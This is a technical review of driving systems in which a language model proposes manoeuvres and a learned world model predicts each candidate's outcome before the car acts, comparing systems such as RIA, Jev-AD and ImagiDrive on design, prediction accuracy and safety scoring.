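# Checking a language model's driving decisions with a learned world model before the car acts

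## Why check a language model's driving decision before the car acts?

A language-model driver is a driving system in which a language model, or a model built on one, chooses the car's next manoeuvre or trajectory. The model reads a description of the traffic and names an action, such as "change lane left", and ordinary control software converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking. Researchers adopted this approach because language models have common-sense knowledge about traffic, can take a passenger's request in everyday speech and can give reasons for their choices. But they are weak at prediction. A manoeuvre that sounds right can still end in a collision, because its name doesn't indicate where the other cars will be two seconds later.

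One remedy is rollout screening. Before the car acts, a second learned model predicts the next second or two of traffic for each action under consideration, and the system uses those predictions to pick a safe one. *Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, RIA. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) presents a closely related system, Jev-AD.

### What goes in and what comes out

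Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, gave their models only a page of driving guidelines and four measurements: the car's speed, and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes. Time to collision is the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present speeds, so a car 12 metres behind and closing at 8 metres per second is 1.5 seconds away. The models replied with one digit, which stood for turn left, idle, turn right, go faster or slow down. RIA's prompt is longer and covers traffic lights, pedestrians and the car's recent decisions, and the reply includes a reason. Other driving systems use vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, and return a trajectory, which is a list of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds.

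Qu and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from Interstate 80 in California and added their own simulated car. In one test, the passenger made an ordinary request to move to the left lane while another car was approaching in that lane at 18 metres per second. Working from a text description of the scene, the decision model turned left at once, and the two cars collided 0.95 seconds later. When the same model received predicted consequences for each possible action instead of that description, it waited 1.5 seconds and then changed lanes safely.

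To get this right from text alone, a model has to subtract one position from another to find the gap, subtract the speeds to find how fast the gap is closing, and divide the first result by the second. It also has the harder task of guessing whether the driver behind will brake, which depends on what the car itself does. Jev, the decision model in this example, returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text, so it cannot work through the arithmetic in writing. Models that write out their reasoning can, but they can take seconds to do it, and a decision is due every fraction of a second. Images do not obviously solve the problem either. *WorldVLM* (2026) describes vision-language driving models as having trouble with spatial reasoning where precise geometry and motion prediction matter.

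Sun and colleagues stress a different failure, which they call physical hallucination, where the language model outputs an action the car cannot physically perform. The Interstate 80 lane change was physically possible, but the other car made it dangerous.

### Language models driving alone

Anvar and colleagues tested how well two small open language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, drive with no prediction to check their decisions. Each model drove 100 episodes in each of three settings in highway-env, a simple simulator of multi-lane traffic. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional driver by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision and the mean speed. We converted the speeds from the study's speed score, on which 0 means 20 metres per second and 1 means 30.

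| Setting | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B | Reinforcement learning (50,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 87% at 22.3 m/s | 91% at 20.7 m/s | 89% at 26.8 m/s |
| Highway, lighter version | 72% at 22.6 m/s | 94% at 20.5 m/s | 79% at 26.4 m/s |
| Merge | 31% at 25.6 m/s | 75% at 21.4 m/s | 73% at 27.4 m/s |

Gemma's 94% is the best safety figure in the table, but it means less than it seems to because the model drove barely above the bottom of the speed scale and never changed lane in 300 episodes. Qwen changed lane ten times in its 300. The prompt asked for about 30 metres per second whenever that was safe, but it also put safety first and allowed slowing down when unsure, which explains some of the caution. Both models were still more cautious than the prompt required. With 6 seconds to the car ahead and a speed of 25 metres per second, both chose to idle instead of speeding up. With 1 second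 to the car ahead, 1 second in the left lane and 4 seconds in the right, both slowed down, although the guidelines favoured moving to the right lane.

Slow driving also makes collisions less likely in the simulator, because faster traffic overtakes the car and pulls away, leaving fewer vehicles nearby to hit. A high success rate can therefore come from excessive caution and this quirk of the test. On a real motorway, driving that slowly would endanger the vehicles behind. In the one setting where Qwen drove at a reasonable speed, it crashed in 69% of episodes. Any test of a screening system has to report progress as well as collisions, or it could reward slow driving.

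The study is imperfect evidence of the inference problem, though, because the prompt supplied times to collision, so the models didn't have to do the arithmetic that the Interstate 80 case required. The prompt gave no sign of what merging drivers intended, and Anvar and colleagues think this is why merging went worst. Both models are also small, from 2025, and were chosen because they run on a single graphics card. The study leaves open whether larger models share the bias towards caution.

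### World models, rollouts and tests

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. For the Interstate 80 scene, it would take the recent positions and speeds of the car, the vehicle coming up in the left lane and their neighbours, and predict where each will be a moment later. The prediction is action-conditioned if the car's own intended action is one of the inputs. "Move left now" and "stay in lane" then produce different predictions, and the one for the lane change can include the driver behind braking. A step-by-step prediction under one candidate action is called a rollout, and its horizon is how far ahead it reaches, which is 1 second in RIA and 2 seconds in Jev-AD. The simplest alternative is constant-velocity prediction, which moves every other vehicle forward at its present speed and heading, so it cannot show other drivers reacting.

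In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it faces next. If the car moves left and the driver behind brakes, the system makes its next decision in that new situation. An open-loop test only compares a planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording, and a planner can easily score well on one without being good at driving. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that on nuScenes, a popular collection of recordings, "blind" planners that received only the car's own past motion reached state-of-the-art scores.

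RIA and Jev-AD both ran on privileged state, meaning exact positions and speeds read from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate these from cameras and other sensors, so the results don't include failures caused by estimation errors, such as misjudging the distance to the vehicle behind.

Three test beds come up repeatedly in this field:

- CARLA is a 3D simulator of town driving, and RIA's tests took place there.
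- Highway-env is the much simpler simulator that Anvar and colleagues used, with freeways, merges, roundabouts and five possible manoeuvres.
- NAVSIM takes real recordings and scores a planned four-second trajectory while all other road users replay what they did on the day, so nobody reacts to the car.

NAVSIM's score, PDMS, has this form in *NAVSIM*:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

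NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. An at-fault crash with another road user, or leaving the drivable area, sets the whole score to zero. The fraction averages progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A newer version of the benchmark adds synthetic follow-up scenes and, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), more terms for traffic rules and comfort.

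In RIA, the language model first proposes a manoeuvre, such as a lane change to the left, and the system generates a few candidate actions, such as a gentle, a normal and a fast version. The world model predicts a rollout for each candidate. A formula then gives each rollout a safety score, based for instance on the closest approach to any other vehicle. The system picks the candidate with the best score unless a hard rule, such as braking when a collision is imminent, overrides it, and the low-level controller executes the choice. The system then adds a short account of the predictions and the outcome to the language model's next prompt, to make it less likely to propose the same bad lane change half a second later. Jev-AD instead predicts the consequences of every available action first, and its decision model chooses after reading descriptions of them. In simulated merging, this cut its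 collision rate from 26.0% to 2.4%.

Most work on driving world models has had aims other than screening decisions. *PlanWAM* (2026) divides the field into models that generate and simulate future scenes and models that help with the driving itself. A survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), divides it by use into controllable simulators, state spaces for planning, and sources of training signal. A model that produces training video or simulated tests is used before the car sets out, and engineers can throw away a bad clip. A screening model must predict what will happen in the current scene within a fraction of a second, and a bad prediction can send the car into an occupied lane. Training video should also look real, whereas a screening model needs to rank candidate actions correctly by danger. Sun and colleagues designed RIA's world model around that ranking and did not try to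 produce realistic images.

### Where the idea came from

Predicting before acting is much older than language models. Model predictive control, a standard engineering method, uses known equations of motion to search for the sequence of control inputs that does best over the short period ahead. It applies the first input, then plans again from the new situation.

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) kept the constant replanning but replaced the known equations with a model learned from images. Its agent, PlaNet, compresses images into a small internal ("latent") state. It samples many action sequences, predicts the total reward of each, and repeatedly narrows the search around the best ones. It then takes the first action and plans again. The tasks were simulated ones, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. The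 paper lists difficulties of planning with learned models that apply equally to traffic: errors accumulate over many steps, the models fail to represent several possible futures, and they are overconfident outside their training data. The planner could also easily exploit the mistakes of a purely deterministic model. PlaNet therefore splits the internal state into a deterministic part, which carries memory, and a random part, which allows for more than one future. RIA's world model follows this design. Dreamer, a successor to PlaNet, learned its behaviour from latent predictions instead of searching afresh at every step.

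*Driving into the Future* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) took the step of choosing among imagined road scenes, using a world model called Drive-WM. An existing planner supplies candidate trajectories for going straight, turning left and turning right, and Drive-WM generates a video of each future as the car's surrounding cameras would record it. The system runs object and map detectors on each video, then scores the trajectory by multiplying a reward for keeping clear of other road users by a reward for keeping to the lane. It picks the trajectory with the highest score. On nuScenes, this brought the planner's collision rate close to what it achieved when told the correct turn, but the test was open-loop. Wang and colleagues also used the model for training, generating views from half a metre off the lane centre to teach the planner to recover. In an appendix, they had GPT-4V, a vision-language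 model, judge imagined futures, including one with a puddle in the road.

Language models became part of the loop at about the same time. In *ADriver-I* (2023) a multimodal language model outputs speed and steering angle, and a video model generates the scene that follows, which becomes the next input. The system can keep driving indefinitely in scenes it generates, but it does not compare alternatives before acting.

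*Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, December 2023) already used a cycle of proposing, checking and reporting back, but without a learned world model. GPT-4 chose a lane in highway-env, and a model predictive controller looked for a safe way to drive in it. If the controller found one, GPT-4 received a message of approval. If not, GPT-4 had to choose again, and if every option failed, the car kept its lane and braked. The car had no collisions in five episodes, which is a very small test. *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (2025) pairs GPT-4o with predictive control in a similar way.

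### Was RIA first?

In May 2026, Sun and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, RIA was the first work to tightly couple a language-model reasoner with an action-conditioned world model in a closed-loop driving pipeline to verify decisions before the car acts. Li, Zhang and colleagues had described a very similar approach in *ImagiDrive* in August 2025.

In ImagiDrive, a vision-language model proposes a trajectory, and a world model generates the camera images that would follow if the car took it. The vision-language model then revises its trajectory using the images for 0.5 and 1.0 seconds ahead. The loop runs for at most five rounds and stops early once the trajectories have more or less settled. Li and colleagues tested it in closed loop in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator of dangerous encounters, where imagining the future lowered the collision rate from 48.6% to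 44.9% with the better of their two language models. ImagiDrive combines a language model with action-conditioned prediction, uses both during driving and was tested in closed loop, so RIA's claim does not hold as a claim about coupling.

ImagiDrive has no safety score. From the trajectories it accumulates over its rounds, it picks the one whose direction is closest to the average. This rule favors consistency, so it gives no protection if the rounds agree on a bad path. Two other systems also came out before RIA. *MindDrive* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) runs "what-if" rollouts to produce candidate trajectories and has a vision-language model score them for safety, comfort and efficiency, but its tests used NAVSIM, where other traffic does not react. The system in *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), published the month before RIA, predicts the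 next camera view from its planned trajectory and then revises the plan.

A narrower claim still holds. None of these earlier systems does all of the following in a closed-loop test: give each of several candidates its own learned rollout, give each an explicit numerical safety score, and return the result to the language model. RIA's bibliography does not list ImagiDrive, MindDrive, or the 2023 GPT-4 design.

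## What does the language model propose, and how does the world model predict the result?

At each decision, RIA sends its language model, DeepSeek V3.2, a prompt in three parts. The first describes the car's current speed, the speed limit, where the road leads, the traffic light, the vehicles and pedestrians ahead, and whether the rules permit a lane change. The second lists the car's recent decisions and the main results of the world model's checks. Sun and colleagues included this part to stop the car from switching back and forth between lanes. The third is a fixed instruction that restricts the reply to a set format and a set list of actions.

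The language model must reply in JSON, a structured text format that software can read directly. The reply contains a decision, a reason and a set of candidate actions, but in the implementation the language model controls only the decision, which must be one of seven broad manoeuvres called action templates. Each template has a predefined group of sub-actions, which are different strengths or styles of the same manoeuvre, and the world model compares these sub-actions.

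| Template | Sub-actions | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | soft, base, hard | the soft version keeps the brake below 0.4 of its range |
| Speed up | soft, base, hard | target speed rises by 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 |
| Speed down | soft, base, hard | target speed falls by 0.8, 1.5 or 2.5 |
| Maintain speed | minus, base, plus | 1 km/h below, at or above the recent speed |
| Lane change left, lane change right | gentle, base, fast | 3 km/h slower, unchanged or 3 km/h faster |
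| Normal behaviour | maintain, decelerate, hard decelerate, stop | four separate actions |

Sun and colleagues give no unit for the "speed up" and "speed down" steps.

### The language model's choice limits the check

The seven templates have 22 sub-actions in total, but the world model compares only three or four at each decision. If the language model picks "speed up" when it should have picked "speed down", the system can swap a hard acceleration for a gentle one, but it does not run a rollout for braking.

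The three versions of a lane change differ even less. The only stated difference between the gentle and fast ones is 6 km/h, which puts the car at most 1.7 metres further along after a one-second rollout. If another vehicle is about to move into the gap, all three are roughly equally bad.

RIA has two partial remedies. A hard rule can force the car to brake when a collision ahead is imminent, or when every candidate breaches a critical limit. The feedback in the next prompt may also lead the language model to choose another template. But the hard rule doesn't cover situations that are risky without being critical. Suppose the gentlest "speed up" candidate would leave 4 metres to the car ahead and braking would leave 9. RIA's score treats a gap as critical only below 3 metres, so the system selects the gentle acceleration, although the low-level controller may still soften it. Only the "normal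 behaviour" template largely avoids this problem, because its group runs from keeping speed to a full stop. Adding a braking option to every other group would be a small change.

Jev-AD avoids this limit by predicting before the decision model chooses. Every half second, its world model predicts the result of each of the five available actions: left, right, idle, faster and slower. "Slower" is therefore still compared with the other actions when a passenger asks to move left. However, each action comes in only one strength. In the simulated tests, "faster" and "slower" each change the target speed by 5 metres per second, so Jev cannot choose between gentle and hard braking.

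In *DA-WAM*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of candidate trajectories that their planner compared on NAVSIM. The score rose from 87.11 with one candidate to 90.76 with 8, 91.89 with 16 and 93.68 with 32, then stayed the same with 64. Their candidates are complete trajectories from a learned generator, so the numbers don't apply to RIA. Still, their planner's score kept rising well beyond the three or four options that RIA compares.

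### RIA's world model, step by step

RIA reads the scene from the simulator as a list of numbers called the structured state. Some describe the car's position, speed, heading and acceleration, its distance from the lane centre and its progress along the route. Others describe the road, including the lane layout, the speed limit, the traffic light and the distance to the stop line. The rest give the relative position and speed of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The world model predicts the same quantities it receives, so ordinary code can detect a shrinking gap or a lane departure from a rollout.

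The model first condenses the neighbours into one summary, using a mechanism called attention:

$$r_i = \frac{(W_q x_e)\cdot(W_k x_i)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}, \qquad c_t = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(W_v x_i)$$

$x_e$ is a vector for the car, $x_i$ is the vector for neighbour $i$, the $W$s are learned matrices and $d$ is a scaling constant. The first formula gives each neighbour a relevance score $r_i$. The second turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, and $c_t$ is the weighted sum. A car that is cutting in fast can therefore get more weight than a closer one that is keeping a steady distance. Sun and colleagues designed the model to do this, but they don't report testing it without the attention step.

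RIA then passes the state and the neighbour summary through a gated recurrent unit, a small network that updates a running record at every step. The record is needed because a single snapshot shows how fast the car ahead is moving, but not whether its driver has begun to brake harder or to turn. The model's internal state also incorporates the car's last action and a random component like PlaNet's.

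The model then predicts the change in the state and adds it to the present state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = s_t + g(h_t, z_t, a_t)$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the present state, $h_t$ the memory, $z_t$ the random component and $a_t$ the action. The prediction is action-conditioned because it depends on $a_t$. A car at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second. The network only has to predict those 2 metres, since the formula already contains the car's position. Sun and colleagues say predicting only the change is numerically more stable than predicting the whole new state.

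The world model produces a rollout by feeding each predicted state, along with any error in it, back in as the next starting point until the rollout covers one second. Its random component could represent both a driver who brakes and one who doesn't, but the published procedure runs only one rollout per candidate, so each candidate's score depends on a single predicted future.

Training adjusts the model to reduce its error over the whole rollout:

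$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^k \left\lVert \hat{s}_{t+k} - s_{t+k} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}$$

The sum adds up the squared differences between the predicted and true states over the $H$ steps of the rollout. The last term regularises the random component, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because the loss covers several steps, it penalises errors that build up, which a one-step loss would miss. The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later steps less weight. Reducing that weight is a slight drawback for screening, because all candidates start from the same state and differ most at the end.

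This loss does not reward ranking the candidates correctly by danger. Sun and colleagues rely on the model's design and training data to produce the correct ranking.

### What RIA's model learns from

Sun and colleagues take their training data from an expert driver, such as CARLA's own Traffic Manager software, with noise added at a setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$. They don't define the setting, but by the usual convention a random action would replace the expert's one time in five. The noise matters because a competent driver rarely gets into trouble, and a model trained only on good driving has little basis for predicting what a bad action leads to. The researchers also kept short stretches of driving from just before collisions, road departures and lane-boundary crossings, to cover the situations where the choice of action matters most. The data may still contain too few of the collisions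 themselves.

Each training example contains a state, the action the car took and the next state. No example shows what a different action would have led to from the same moment, so the world model has to infer this from similar moments.

### Jev-AD's world model reads text

Qu and colleagues built their world model, which they call a language world model, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. It reads a description of the scene, and two small networks attached to it turn its internal state into numbers rather than text.

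The description covers four snapshots, half a second apart, of the car and up to eight of the nearest vehicles within 100 metres. In the simulated tests, it also includes the car's last three actions. For each candidate action, one of the small networks outputs the acceleration and steering angle of every listed vehicle at ten moments over the next two seconds. A bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front wheel and one rear wheel, turns these controls into paths. At each step of a twentieth of a second, it uses the vehicle's speed and steering angle to compute its turning rate, then moves the vehicle along its heading. A predicted car therefore cannot slide sideways or turn on the spot. RIA's model instead adds a learned change to every number in the state. Sun and colleagues describe no such constraint on motion, so a predicted position could in principle disagree with the predicted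 speed.

In the merging tests, two Jev-AD cars decide at the same moment, so neither has the other's current choice as an input. The other small network estimates that choice. Jev-AD then makes a prediction for each action the other car has at least a 20% chance of taking, and keeps the worst outcome. This is more cautious than relying on a single best guess. Ordinary code measures the resulting paths and writes a short phrase about each action for Jev to read.

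The language model reads the scene once per decision, and only the small network processes each action separately. This is a large part of what makes it practical for Jev-AD to predict the result of every available action.

Unlike RIA's training data, Qu and colleagues' data include the outcomes of actions that the car did not take. At every decision in the training drives, the researchers simulated each candidate action for two seconds from the same starting point. This produced 1.86 million outcomes from 510,000 situations in simulated traffic, and 0.93 million from 209,000 situations in replayed motorway recordings. In about half of the drives, they also forced the car into stretches of arbitrary actions, which added mistakes and recoveries to the data.

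The drivers in the motorway recordings never met the simulated car, so they could not react to it. When the simulated car gets in a recorded vehicle's way, a standard car-following formula takes control of that vehicle. The world model has therefore learned the formula's reactions, which may differ from those of human drivers.

### Images and latent states

Li and colleagues generated ImagiDrive's future camera images on nuScenes with Vista, a video model that has 2.5 billion parameters and makes each clip in 50 noise-removal steps. The generated frames often have soft edges and ghosting, so the researchers blurred and distorted some training images to prepare the vision-language model for them. They also show a failure in a rainy traffic jam. The generated future looked almost the same as the present and gave the planner little useful information. The plan leaned towards moving forward in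 the third planning round and towards braking in the fifth, though the car avoided a collision either way.

Other systems predict latent states, as PlaNet does, without generating images. *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) describes a model that predicts future features on a grid seen from above. Both this prediction and the planner take a vision-language model's internal state as input. A small decoder can turn the features into a labelled map that a person can inspect. A learned reward function scores the imagined futures, and during training the planner learns more from trajectories with higher scores.

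DA-WAM's predictions are even further from anything a person could read. Each of its 32 candidate trajectories gets eight vectors of 256 numbers, which a learned scorer uses to rate the trajectory. Zhong and colleagues tested whether predicting separately for each candidate helped. Before a final round of safety training, the planner scored 93.46 with separate predictions, 93.31 with no prediction, and 92.81 when all candidates shared one prediction.

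A gain of 0.15 points is small, but a larger one would be hard to show on NAVSIM. Its traffic never reacts to the car, so there are no reactions from other drivers to predict. The training data have a similar gap, because a recording shows only what followed the human driver's action and not what the scene would have looked like after any other action.

The choice of representation largely decides what software can check before the car acts:

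| System | What the world model predicts | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIA | positions, speeds, lane offsets | gaps, lane departure, crossing a stop line | anything missing from the list, such as a puddle |
| Jev-AD | accelerations and steering angles, converted to paths | time of collision, time to collision, final lane | anything other than the motion of the listed vehicles |
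| ImagiDrive | camera images | visible hazards of any kind | distances and closing speeds |
| DriveWorld-VLA | features on an overhead grid | road layout, after decoding | fine detail that the decoded map leaves out |
| DA-WAM | eight vectors per trajectory | nothing directly | whether the vectors register a collision at all |

*DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for keeping the geometry explicit. The system uses a front camera to predict a map of where the road is and which space vehicles will occupy at each moment. A fixed rule then places the car's four corners and centre on the map along each planned trajectory and counts violations. The researchers also trained a network on 66,385 labelled examples to make the same judgement from the same map. It did no better than the rule on NAVSIM's extended score, with a difference of −0.01 points (95% confidence interval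 −0.15 to +0.14).

The map was the weaker part. The car's clearance from the road edge differed by 0.50 metres on average between the predicted and true maps. RIA and Jev-AD avoid this error only because they use privileged state. Explicit rules can also be too crude. Yu and colleagues found that their rule, even on the true map, caught only 79% of the trajectories that the official evaluator failed for a collision, in a test on scenes chosen for being difficult. They attribute part of the disagreement to the coarse grid and the small number of points on the car.

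### How accurate are the predictions?

On data kept out of training, RIA's predicted positions were off by 0.34 metres on average over one second, and by 0.85 metres at the end of it. Heading was typically off by 1.2 to 2.5 degrees, and speed by 0.3 to 0.6 metres per second. Sun and colleagues do not say whether the position errors are for the car itself, the vehicles around it or both.

RIA's published results also include no figure for constant-velocity prediction on the same data, which makes the model's error hard to judge. For a vehicle that brakes steadily on a straight road, constant-velocity prediction is wrong by half the deceleration times the square of the elapsed time. Its error would reach 0.85 metres after one second only if the vehicle braked at 1.7 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking, and would be smaller for any vehicle that changed speed more gently. RIA's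 model may well be more accurate where drivers brake hard or turn, but the published averages don't show this.

Qu and colleagues made this comparison for 27,030 candidate actions in simulated traffic and 19,383 in replayed motorway traffic, measuring warnings as well as distances. Jev-AD labels an action dangerous when it predicts a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. A false alarm is a safe action that the model labels dangerous.

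| Traffic | Prediction method | Dangerous actions detected | False alarms | Collisions detected | Median position error at 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Constant velocity | 89.1% | 6.1% | 95.1% | 1.07 m |
| Simulated | Copy of the simulator | 95.3% | 0.6% | 96.9% | not given |
| Simulated | Jev-AD's world model | 94.6% | 2.9% | 97.8% | 0.29 m |
| Replayed | Constant velocity | 92.3% | 17.0% | 95.1% | 0.98 m |
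| Replayed | Jev-AD's world model | 92.7% | 10.0% | 91.3% | 0.56 m |

In simulation, the world model comes close to a copy of the simulator, though the copy isn't perfect because it assumes that the other Jev-AD car will stay idle. The world model has its clearest advantage on the roundabout, where constant-velocity prediction assumes that cars keep going straight even though the road bends. Constant-velocity prediction missed 29% of dangerous actions there, and the world model missed 7.5%.

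The world model's advantage is narrower in replayed traffic. The two methods detect about the same share of dangerous actions, and the world model raises fewer false alarms. For vehicles that react to the car, its median error is 0.28 metres, against 1.19 for constant velocity, but the car-following formula controls these vehicles. In one case in twenty, however, the world model misplaces a surrounding vehicle by more than 2.05 metres in replayed traffic and by more than 3.65 metres in simulation.

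### Why a small average error does not guarantee the right choice

In replayed traffic, the world model's median position error was little more than half that of constant-velocity prediction, yet it missed 8.7% of the collisions, while the simpler method missed 4.9%. This is probably partly because constant-velocity prediction raises more alarms, both correct and false. If Qu and colleagues had tuned it to the world model's false-alarm rate, it would have detected only 85% of the dangerous actions. Even so, choosing between the methods by position error alone would have meant picking the one that missed more collisions.

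Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated this effect in a small artificial world where an agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the world affect the task, and the other six are distractions. They built two world models whose total errors differed by only 1%, and gave both to the same planner. The planner succeeded 97% of the time when the errors were in the distractions, but only 37% of the time when most of the error was in the numbers that affect the task. Across 55 models, total error correlated only weakly with success (−0.25).

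Rare events caused a further problem. One model learned from random movement, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that picking up the key means carrying it, and the planner failed every time. The equivalent in traffic might be a driver who brakes hard once in a thousand seconds. A model could fail to predict that braking and still have a small average error. RIA's extra data from just before failures address this risk, and the grid experiment offers mild support for this approach. When Wang and colleagues gave key events more weight in training, success rose from 75% to 79%, which is within the margin of error. A grid with twelve numbers is much simpler than a road, and the experiment shows only that the problem can occur.

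Sun and colleagues write that RIA's errors are small enough to keep the ranking of candidates stable. This is plausible because some errors cancel out. If every rollout places the car ahead half a metre too far away, the order of the candidates usually stays the same. Yu and colleagues rely on the same effect when they compare trajectories on a single predicted map.

Errors that depend on the action do not cancel. If the model underestimates how sharply the driver behind will brake when the car changes lane, only the lane-change rollouts will be wrong. In RIA, the slowest and fastest versions of "maintain speed" also end up at most 0.56 metres apart after one second, which is less than the model's final error of 0.85 metres. An error that all candidates share still matters wherever the system applies a fixed limit, such as the 3-metre gap.

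Sun and colleagues report no test of whether the world model ranks the candidate actions correctly. They could do this straightforwardly in a simulator by running each candidate from the same saved moment, measuring how close the car came to other road users, and counting how often the candidate ranked safest was actually the safest. Qu and colleagues already simulate every candidate this way to produce their training data, but they report detected dangers and false alarms, not how often the predicted order was right.

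## How is the safest candidate chosen?

RIA reduces each rollout to a single number, its cost, and executes the candidate with the lowest cost. The cost adds up three penalties:

$$C = p_{\text{crit}} + p_{\text{dist}} + p_{\text{lane}}$$

The first two depend on $d$, the smallest predicted distance in metres between the car and any other road user during the rollout:

$$p_{\text{crit}} = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } d < 3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dist}} = \max(0,\ 8 - d)^2$$

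A candidate that stays at least 8 metres from everyone pays nothing. Below 8 metres the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, and below 3 metres the formula adds a flat 100. The third penalty depends on $l$, the car's largest sideways offset in metres:

$$p_{\text{lane}} = \begin{cases} 2.0 \times \max(0,\ l - 2.8) & \text{during a lane change} \\ 8.0 \times \max(0,\ l - 1.5) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

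The limit is looser during a lane change because the car has to leave its lane. Sun and colleagues define the safety score as the negative of the cost, so the candidate with the lowest cost has the highest safety score.

Suppose the language model has chosen "speed up" behind a slower vehicle, and none of the three versions strays from the lane:

| Candidate | Smallest distance | Flat penalty | Distance penalty | Cost |
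|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 6.5 m | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Base | 5.0 m | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Hard | 2.7 m | 100 | 28.09 | 128.09 |

RIA picks the soft version. The distances in this example differ widely to make the arithmetic clear. Three real speed-ups would usually differ much less after one second.

When no candidate has a lane penalty, the cost never falls as $d$ shrinks, so below 8 metres RIA picks the candidate with the largest $d$. Replacing the 100 with 1,000, or removing the square, would not change the choice. The sizes of the penalties matter only when RIA has to weigh distance against lane position. For example, RIA chooses a candidate that drifts 2.5 metres from the lane centre and stays 7 metres clear of traffic (cost 9) over one that holds the lane and passes another road user at 4.9 metres (cost 9.6). Outside a lane change, a candidate would have to drift an extra 12.5 metres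 to match the flat 100, so lane position almost never justifies coming within 3 metres of another road user.

### What the cost leaves out

The cost function does not reward progress. If the nearest vehicle is less than 8 metres ahead, the slowest version is chosen, even if it only widens the gap from 7.5 to 7.6 metres. If the nearest vehicle is behind, the function favours the fastest version, so a tailgater can make the car speed up.

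If every candidate stays at least 8 metres from everyone and within the lane limits, they all score zero and tie. This is normal on an open road, so the tie-breaking rule may decide how briskly the car drives for much of a journey. Sun and colleagues do not state the rule. Software that searches a list for the smallest number often returns the first of any that tie. If RIA works this way and lists the gentlest version first, it would always choose the softest "speed up" on an empty road. Under "maintain speed" it would choose 1 km/h below the recent speed, which could gradually slow the car if repeated at every decision.

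Ranking by progress after safety would settle these ties. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) ranks trajectories by safety first and separates equally safe ones by how close they end to the target, then by the shorter distance travelled. This rule would suit RIA because RIA's cost treats every distance above 8 metres as equally safe. Below 8 metres it would change little, since two candidates rarely have exactly the same $d$.

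Another option is to include progress in the score. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) scores each imagined future on time to collision, progress and comfort, then multiplies the result by a safety factor that falls when the world model predicts a collision, and falls further the earlier the collision occurs. A candidate with a predicted collision therefore gets little credit for progress. But among candidates without one, a faster candidate can win despite a shorter time to collision, so the score's weights determine how much safety margin the system will give up for speed.

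RIA's cost also doesn't account for how fast a gap is closing. A rollout that ends 6 metres behind another car has a cost of 4 whether the two cars are travelling at the same speed or closing at 10 metres per second, which would leave 0.6 seconds before a collision. The 8-metre limit stays the same at every speed, though a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 8 metres in 0.27 seconds, far less than a driver's reaction time. The low-level controller uses time to collision in a separate risk score, but that score isn't used to choose the candidate.

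It is also unclear what $d$ measures. Sun and colleagues call it the distance to surrounding agents, without saying whether it runs between the centres of the vehicles or between their bodies. The difference is large. Take cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, in lanes 3.5 metres wide:

- If $d$ runs from centre to centre, a car touching the one in front has a $d$ of 4.5 metres. This costs 12.25 and doesn't trigger the flat 100, so the formula would treat the start of a rear-end collision as a moderately close approach.
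- If $d$ is the gap between the bodies, a car driving alongside in the next lane is only 1.7 metres away. Every candidate could then count as critical in ordinary two-lane traffic.

Separate limits for the distance ahead and the distance to the side would avoid both problems.

RIA's cost also has no term for crossing the stop line at a red light, although its rollouts contain the information ordinary code would need to detect this. A rollout that runs the light is therefore assigned no higher cost than one that stops, and only the language model and the low-level controller can prevent the car from running it.

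### When no candidate is safe

Choosing the lowest-cost option always yields a choice, even if every option is dangerous. Three lane changes that come within 2.7, 2.0 and 1.0 metres of another car would have costs of about 128, 136 and 149, so the first would be selected.

RIA has two hard rules in addition to scoring. Before running any rollouts, it checks whether a collision ahead is imminent. If so, it skips the world model and executes a fallback such as immediate braking. Sun and colleagues do not give the threshold at which a collision counts as imminent. Because this rule checks only for collisions ahead, a car approaching from the side or from behind can affect the decision only through the rollouts. RIA also doesn't run a rollout for the emergency braking, so it doesn't check whether the driver behind has room to stop. The second rule applies after scoring and overrides the chosen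 candidate if all candidates breach critical limits.

If a rollout fails or returns nothing, RIA falls back on the middle version of the language model's template, where there is one. For "speed up", the car then accelerates normally without any check from the world model. RIA also executes a candidate directly if it is the only one, or if the template has no predefined group of sub-actions. Using the gentlest version after a failed rollout would be more cautious, and for some templates braking would be safer still.

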